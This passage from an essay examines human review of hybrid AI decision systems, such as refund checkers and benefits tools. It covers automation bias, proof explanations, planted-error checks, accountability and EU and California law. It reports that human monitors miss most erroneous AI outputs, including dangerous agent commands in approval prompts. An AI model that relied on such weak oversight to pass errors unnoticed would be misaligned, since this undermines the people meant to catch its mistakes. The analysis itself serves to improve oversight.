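The argument does not show that human oversight must fail. Green's evidence comes largely from people who used risk scores and similar predictions, which are harder to check than a claim a clerk can compare with flight records. But the people who design the system should have to demonstrate that this difference makes human review more reliable.

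### Whether a symbolic explanation helps

A hybrid system can show a clerk the rules and premises behind a refund, which a purely neural system cannot do in the same way. No published experiment appears to have tested the natural expectation that this helps reviewers catch more errors. Such a test would compare reviewers of a hybrid system who saw a rule, counterexample or proof beside the answer with reviewers who saw only the answer.

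The closest evidence is mixed. Siu's participants did badly at working out what formal specifications implied, but they were not reviewing a particular decision. Hossain and colleagues designed a fuller approval screen, and volunteers who tested it approved fewer unsafe requests, though the screen added information about the agent's actions rather than a proof. Drug alerts usually name the rule behind them, such as an interaction between two drugs, yet doctors still override many alerts inappropriately.

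Explanations of neural output have often failed to help reviewers catch errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites research in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors.

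Citations had a similar effect on CORA's users. When the physicians were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions (92%) if they thought none of the citations supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) if they thought at least one did. They also adopted correct advice more often when they perceived support (76.9% versus 34%). Chanda and colleagues did not assign convincing citations at random, so the harder questions may have had both more convincing citations and less confident physicians. The result is still a warning for hybrid systems, because a proof looks even more convincing than a citation. A clerk who sees "valid" may think this confirms that the airline cancelled the flight.

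*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a machine more when its answer is harder to verify. A good symbolic explanation could make verification easier by reducing a long case to the two or three facts that decide the refund. For the Lisbon refund, the screen could show "the airline cancelled the flight" beside the flight record for 3 May, so the clerk would have a specific fact to check.

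#### Explaining proofs in plain English

A clerk can use a proof only if somebody translates it for her, and that translation can be wrong too. Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, address this problem for financial compliance. A certificate is a record that a program can check, such as a path showing that a process can reach a forbidden state. Their system works in three steps:

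1. One neural network turns the certificate into an English explanation, copying the names of states directly to avoid inventing any.
2. A second network reconstructs the certificate from the English alone.
3. A symbolic program compares the reconstruction with the original.

An explanation counts as sound if the reconstruction contains no fact absent from the original. In a test on 420 certificates, 90.0% of the system's explanations passed, compared with 76.1% for the best pair of general-purpose language models. The system generated explanations in up to 37 ways and used the comparison to choose among them, because the best single method passed only 61.7%. The system's pass rate fell to 82.4% on phrasing that was not in its training data.

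Most of the 42 failures involved one wrong fact. In 20 of them, the explanation named the right state but gave it the wrong role, which a busy reader could easily miss. An office could withhold any explanation that fails the comparison and show the original certificate to a specialist.

A sound explanation may also leave something out, because the soundness measure detects only false additions. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore report coverage separately. An explanation of a refund that mentioned the cancelled flight but omitted the premise about accepting another flight could be sound and still mislead the clerk.

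The people who run the compliance processes said they understood the explanations and could act on them. The 90% describes how faithfully the English matches the certificate. Rodriguez and colleagues left a formal evaluation with human readers to future work, so it is still unknown whether the explanations help anyone catch an error.

A useful trial for a refund office would randomly assign clerks to see the verdict alone, the verdict and its premises, or the verdict, its premises and the rules. The researchers would plant false premises in some cases and faulty rules in others, then measure how often clerks caught the errors and how often they rejected correct verdicts. The extra information might well help clerks spot false premises without helping them spot faulty rules.

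### Ways to improve the catch rate

Supporters of human review can fairly reply that much of this evidence comes from poorly designed reviews. They propose planting errors for reviewers to find, giving them fewer cases and having them judge independently, and there is some evidence for each of these changes.

#### Planted errors

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends planting "canaries", which measure attention and may also improve it. People are worse at finding things that seldom appear. In a study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searching images for particular objects missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The group later reduced misses of rare objects by adding short bursts of practice in which the objects were common and people got immediate feedback.

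This supports planting errors often enough that clerks expect to find some, and telling them immediately when they miss one. But searching a picture is quite different from comparing a letter with a flight record, and clerks may learn to recognise the planted cases. The airline would need to base these cases on real mistakes and make sure it never pays a fake claim that a clerk approves.

#### Fewer cases

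Anthropic's testers caught 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but 5% later, and the radiologists also did worse as the morning went on. Both declines suggest that shorter sessions would help, and cutting the number of irrelevant alerts should have a similar effect. But tiredness explains only part of the problem, because the testers missed 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Reducing the caseload also gives clerks time to check facts that aren't on the screen, which may matter more than reducing tiredness.

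#### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which even physicians deferred more to the machine when they saw its answer first, especially when a language model's explanation came first. This supports the earlier suggestion that a clerk record her own decision before seeing the system's.

The benefit of answering first has limits. CORA's users always did so, yet they gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI advice as both a first and a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but the trial did not show that physicians working with the AI did better than the AI alone.

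Independent judgement also takes more work, since the clerk has to calculate the refund herself. An airline might reserve it for large payments and a sample of routine ones. A second clerk should examine any case where the first clerk's recorded decision differs from the checker's, so that the first clerk never has to decide alone whether to defer to the checker.

#### Showing when to be suspicious

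A fourth remedy is to show reviewers which outputs need closer checking. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomized trial with 72 physicians trained in AI, who again diagnosed six cases with optional advice from a language model, this time ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's overall accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was the average of judgments by three language models from different families.

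The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The interval is wide, and the trial does not show how much of the gain came from the general accuracy figure and how much from the lights. Still, it provides randomized evidence that a case-by-case warning can help when the advice is sometimes wrong.

A hybrid system could produce such warnings when, for example, translations disagree, a remark is left untranslated or no record confirms a premise. The last warning is especially useful for the Lisbon refund, where a light based only on agreement between models could be green. A light that turned amber whenever the flight record was missing would prompt the clerk to look for it.

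## Whether someone must answer for the decision

Some people would keep a clerk even if she made the checker no more accurate, because they think a person should answer for every consequential decision. A customer who is refused can ask the clerk for her reasons and try to change her mind, and the airline can discipline her if she was careless. Nobody can do any of this with a solver. Lorena Gonzalez, a California union leader, made a related argument that doesn't depend on how often the machine is wrong. In a press release from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, she appealed to "the dignity of work" in asking the governor to require human oversight when employers fire people.

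The drawback of this view is clearest when the clerk makes the results worse. Suppose a checker alone gets 0.5% of refusals wrong, and a clerk's review raises that to 1%. An airline with 10,000 refusals a year would wrongly refuse another 50 customers so that a person made the decision in all 10,000 cases. Most of those 50 would presumably prefer the money to having a person make the decision.

The airline could also give customers someone to talk to without requiring that person to approve decisions beforehand. Every refusal could include the name of an employee who must explain it and can reverse it. That would meet most of the demand for an answer for decisions about fares. It works less well for a refused operation, because a reversal may come too late.

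### The people who sign the rules

Supporters of the logic checker reply that whoever wrote and signed the rules already answers for each decision. A manager who signs Rule 2 has decided in advance that passengers who accept another flight get no refund. Lawmakers likewise answer for a tax rate without approving each tax bill. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, supports part of this reply. Article 5(2) makes the organisation that controls the use of personal data responsible for handling it fairly and accurately, whether or not a clerk looked at the case.

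The reply is convincing when the rule is at fault, but less so when a premise is wrong. The manager who signed Rule 1 never decided that the airline had cancelled the Lisbon flight. If the language model got that wrong, someone else must answer for it, most naturally whoever approved the model for this work. An airline that relies on this reply should therefore record who approved the translation and who approved each version of the rules.

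A signature also means little if the signer hasn't read what she signed. Approving 1,467 machine-drafted rules in an afternoon is not much better than clicking "approve" on a refund. Robodebt had responsible officials, but that did not by itself help the people who had to disprove the debts it claimed they owed.

### When the reviewer only takes the blame

The opposite worry is that a reviewer without real power shields others from blame but does not protect the customer. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. The clerk takes the blame for a bad refund, while the faulty system stays in use.

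*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller et al., 2025) illustrates this with the first recorded death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car. In March 2018, an Uber employee sat at the wheel of a test car in Arizona, ready to take over if the software failed. She had had nothing to do for 19 minutes. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash, but Uber had not programmed it to recognise jaywalkers, and it misclassified her for the next 4.1 seconds. It first warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, about as long as a person takes to react.

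The driver was allegedly watching her phone, so she was partly at fault, and an attentive driver might have braked without any warning. But prosecutors charged only her, not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment. Chiodo and colleagues write that the law failed to hold the company accountable in any way, which is slightly overstated because Uber reached a settlement with members of the victim's family.

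The paper cites four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must understand the system adequately, have the self-control to act on her own judgment, have the power to intervene, and share the aims of the oversight. These conditions are also a reasonable test of whether it is fair to blame her. A clerk who sees only a tool name and an amount fails the first condition. If her manager expects an approval every 30 seconds, she may lack the time to use whatever power she has to intervene.

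### A formal account of the person's role

Chiodo and colleagues describe these arrangements precisely using the oracle machine, a concept from computability theory, the study of what programs can compute. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, ask something outside itself (the oracle) a question, and continue with the answer. Here the oracle is a person, who may be wrong or inconsistent. A question counts as a "real query" if different answers lead to different sets of possible results. The power to stop the program doesn't count as one.

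In the table, x is the input, g is whatever the machine computes alone, and f is the person's answer.

| Setup | Result | In the refund office |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring (the machine computes a "total function") | g(x), or nothing if the person stops it | A clerk can release a proposed refund or halt it |
| Endpoint action (a "many-one reduction") | f(g(x)) | The system lists a refund, a voucher and a refusal, and a clerk chooses one |
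| Involved interaction (a "Turing reduction") | Depends on several answers, and each question can depend on earlier ones | A clerk says who "she" is, the solver runs, and the system then asks whether the hospital letter is genuine |

Many approval gates are only trivial monitoring under this classification. Chiodo and colleagues equate trivial monitoring with being on the loop. Under Baum and Laux's test, however, the same clerk is in the loop, because no payment leaves without her approval. The labels differ because Chiodo and colleagues consider how much she can influence the result.

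Small design choices can move a gate from one row to another. If the clerk's rejection only halts the payment, she is monitoring. If it sends the customer a refusal, she has chosen between two results, which is an endpoint action. If the rejection goes back to the model with a reason and the model tries again, the setup starts to look like an involved interaction.

Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction because the person can bring in her own knowledge and values at several points. But the number of questions is a poor measure of her influence, since they concede that a system could ask pointless questions, such as "What is 1 + 1?", or ask a serious one and ignore the answer. The formal view also leaves out how people handle information. Twenty yes-or-no questions distinguish as many cases as a single choice among 2^20 (1,048,576) options, but nobody could read a list of that many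 refunds.

#### How each setup fails

The paper sorts failures into five groups by whether they come from the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person or outside pressures such as bad laws. The researchers drew the groups from ethics consultations with more than 25 AI start-ups, then compared them with earlier literature. Some developers at these start-ups regarded human error as somebody else's problem. The paper doesn't measure how often each kind of failure occurs.

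Trivial monitoring is the most vulnerable to human failure, because a person with little to do may tire, trust the machine too much or lack the courage to stop it. Endpoint action depends heavily on what the person sees at a single moment. When Notre-Dame cathedral caught fire in 2019, the alarm reported "fire" without an exact location. An employee on his third day sent a guard, who climbed to the attic of the wrong building. More than 30 minutes passed before anyone called the fire brigade.

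Extensive interaction gives the person more chances to catch a mistake, but she may also tire or let a bias build up over many answers. It may be unclear who was supposed to check what. Many small exchanges can also look like careful oversight while barely affecting the result.

#### The trade-off between explaining and assigning responsibility

Chiodo and colleagues claim that these setups involve an unavoidable trade-off. Each question the machine asks shows something about what it is doing, so more questions make the outcome easier to explain. But they also make it harder to tell whose contribution caused an error, because the person's answers shape the machine's next questions, which shape her later answers. If she makes only a single decision at the end, her contribution is clear, but the machine's earlier work remains opaque.

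This argument is plausible for opaque systems, but it isn't a mathematical result, because the formal model contains no measure of explanation or responsibility. A hybrid can avoid part of the trade-off because its solver records the premises and rules it used, so even a single approval can come with a full account of the reasoning. Staff can also reverse a clerk's answer, such as her confirmation that a letter was genuine, and rerun the solver to see whether the result changes.

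The rerun is less informative when a language model selects the questions. If the clerk had called the letter a forgery, the model might have selected different questions, and she might have noticed another problem. Nobody can tell from the log what would have happened.

When nobody can trace the cause, Chiodo and colleagues suggest learning from British asbestos cases. Workers with mesothelioma, a cancer, often could not prove which employer had exposed them to the fatal fibres. Courts held employers liable for materially increasing the risk. At one stage, damages were divided by length of exposure, so an employer responsible for 30% of the exposure paid 30% of the damages. Parliament then allowed victims to recover the full sum from any one employer. A court could treat a software vendor, an airline and an overworked clerk in a similar way. But the asbestos rulings were controversial even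 in their own field, and are only a possible model for AI cases.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to monitor the system, interpret and override its output, disregard an output in a particular case, and stop the system. They must also know the danger of relying on it too much.

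The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who qualifies for essential public benefits but doesn't mention refunds, so an airline's refund assistant is probably not high-risk. Suppose a benefits office uses a language model to read applications and a solver to decide them. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each decision, so the office could send a formally verified refusal without human review if trained staff can monitor the system and reverse its decisions. If nobody could intervene, the system would not comply with Article 14, however good its proofs were.

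Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify how closely staff must watch a system or how many cases each person may oversee. Chiodo and colleagues argue that the word "effectively" rules out trivial monitoring. They may be right if the overseer understands nothing of the case, but the power to stop a system is one of the abilities the article itself calls for. No court has had to apply these duties yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, a 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus, set the dates when they begin. These are 2 December 2027 for uses such as public benefits and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

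Remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, faces a much stricter rule. Paragraph 5 of *Article 14* forbids acting or deciding on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. A formal proof can't replace either person. The exception covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law may treat the requirement as disproportionate. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces a recital (an introductory passage that explains the law) that allows both people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator.

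#### When the last step is a rule engine

The Act applies only to AI systems, so a hybrid might fall outside it if fixed rules make the final decision. Recital 12 excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". But it also counts logic- and knowledge-based methods among the techniques for building AI, so a solver that draws conclusions from hundreds of handwritten rules is not clearly excluded. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding.

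For the benefits office, the likely answers are as follows.

| Design | Is it an AI system under the Act? |
|---|---|
| Applicants tick boxes, and a simple program applies rules that people wrote | Probably not |
| A language model turns applicants' letters into premises, and the same program applies the same rules | Almost certainly, because the language model infers the premises from the text |
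| A language model drafted the rules, people approved them, and applicants tick boxes | Unclear, because people approved the rules but did not define them alone |

The middle row describes most of the hybrids discussed so far. The rule engine comes last, but the whole system still depends on a model that infers what people meant.

The office might then argue that its language model does only a narrow procedural task, which can exempt a system from the high-risk category. Another recital gives the example of turning unstructured data into structured data, which describes translation into premises fairly well. But the exemption is meant for systems that don't materially influence the decision, and the premise "the applicant has no income" could decide the case. The exemption also never applies to a system that profiles people, and automatically assessing someone's finances may count as profiling.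 Courts will have to decide how these provisions apply to hybrids.

### The GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, whatever technology produced the decision. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Verfassungsblog (2023) separates this into three conditions: a decision is made about an individual, it is solely automated, and its effects are serious enough. Proving that the decision follows from the rules does not affect whether it meets these conditions.

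Three exceptions allow such decisions:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

Under the first and third exceptions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. A verified refusal can therefore be lawful without prior human review, but someone must be available to intervene afterwards. The text doesn't specify whether refusing a €240 fare is serious enough for Article 22 to apply. An airline could argue that the sum is small, and a passenger could reply that the refusal denies her a legal right.

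Even under an exception, the decision may not rely on health data unless the person has explicitly consented to that use or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. This rule could apply to a refund that depends on a hospital letter.

The leading case on what counts as a decision is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). A lender refused a woman known as OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ her score but, citing trade secrecy, refused to disclose how it had weighed the details behind it. It also argued that it made no decisions, since its clients decided whom to lend to.

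The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the Court reasoned that a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", and that companies could get around Article 22 if only the bank's final step counted as a decision. The loan applicant would also be less protected, because SCHUFA would not owe her an explanation and the bank could not give one. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions* adds that the Court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

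The judgment did not find that SCHUFA had violated the GDPR, although Chiodo and colleagues describe the company as having done so. The law firm Michalsons explains that the case returned to a court in Wiesbaden, which was to decide whether a German exemption allowed the scoring.

The judgment matters for any hybrid system in which one company checks a claim and another acts on the result. Suppose an outside vendor's checker returns "invalid" and an airline's clerk then refuses the refund almost every time. A passenger could argue that the checker made the real decision and the clerk's click was a formality. But the judgment doesn't settle whether its reasoning about the probability that someone will repay a loan also applies to a logical verdict on a claim. It also doesn't set a rate of agreement above which a reviewer's involvement no longer counts. As with approval prompts, a high rate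 alone would not show that the reviewer was careless.

### Two California laws that require a person

California has gone further for health insurance. *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) bars an "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may make that determination, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

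West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025) reported that the law took effect in January 2025 and described it as a ban on denials based solely on AI. The law's text is stricter because it lets software inform the physician but not issue the denial. A denial with no reviewer would clearly break the law, even if it came from a plain rule engine with a perfect proof.

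The ban on software covers only denying, delaying and modifying care, not approving it, and a separate provision lets an insurer's ordinary staff approve requests. An insurer could therefore argue that a checker may approve a scan by itself. The main objection is that the text reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for professionals, which could also cover approvals. The text also sets no minimum time for a review, so it leaves open whether a physician who signs a stack of prepared denials has considered each patient.

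An insurer that sends only unsettled cases to people must also meet deadlines. Decisions are generally due within five business days of receiving the necessary information, or within 72 hours in urgent cases. If an "undetermined" case waits too long for review, the delay in care could be unlawful.

#### Firing and discipline

The second law, SB 947 (the No Robo Bosses Act), was enacted on 30 September 2026 and applies from 1 July 2027. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or fire someone. If the employer relies "primarily" on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate it, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output.

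Suppose a shop's language model reads managers' notes, and a rule engine concludes that an employee has three unexcused absences, which the shop's rules punish with dismissal. Under the bill, a dismissal based on that conclusion alone would be unlawful, but a human reviewer would be allowed to corroborate the conclusion with the same notes the system used. She might then discover that one absence was a hospital visit, but she would not have to consider whether the rule is fair. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill required more of the reviewer, namely an "independent investigation."

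Unlike the health insurance law, SB 947 may not cover a pure rule engine. It covers only processes derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence, and it excludes calculators and databases. A fixed rule that counts absences might therefore fall outside it, although "data analytics" is a broad term and an employee could argue that it includes such a rule. If the system also uses a language model to read the notes, the law almost certainly covers it.

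The statute also doesn't define "primarily", and National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) predicts that this will lead to litigation. Once an employee shows that the employer used such a system for the decision, the employer has to prove either that the system played too small a part to trigger the duty to corroborate or that the employer complied with the law.

The two laws also differ in whom people can contact about a decision. After an automated firing decision, the employer must tell the employee that a person corroborated it and give her someone to contact, who need not be the person who corroborated it. When an insurer refuses care, its written notice to the patient's doctor must give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for the denial.
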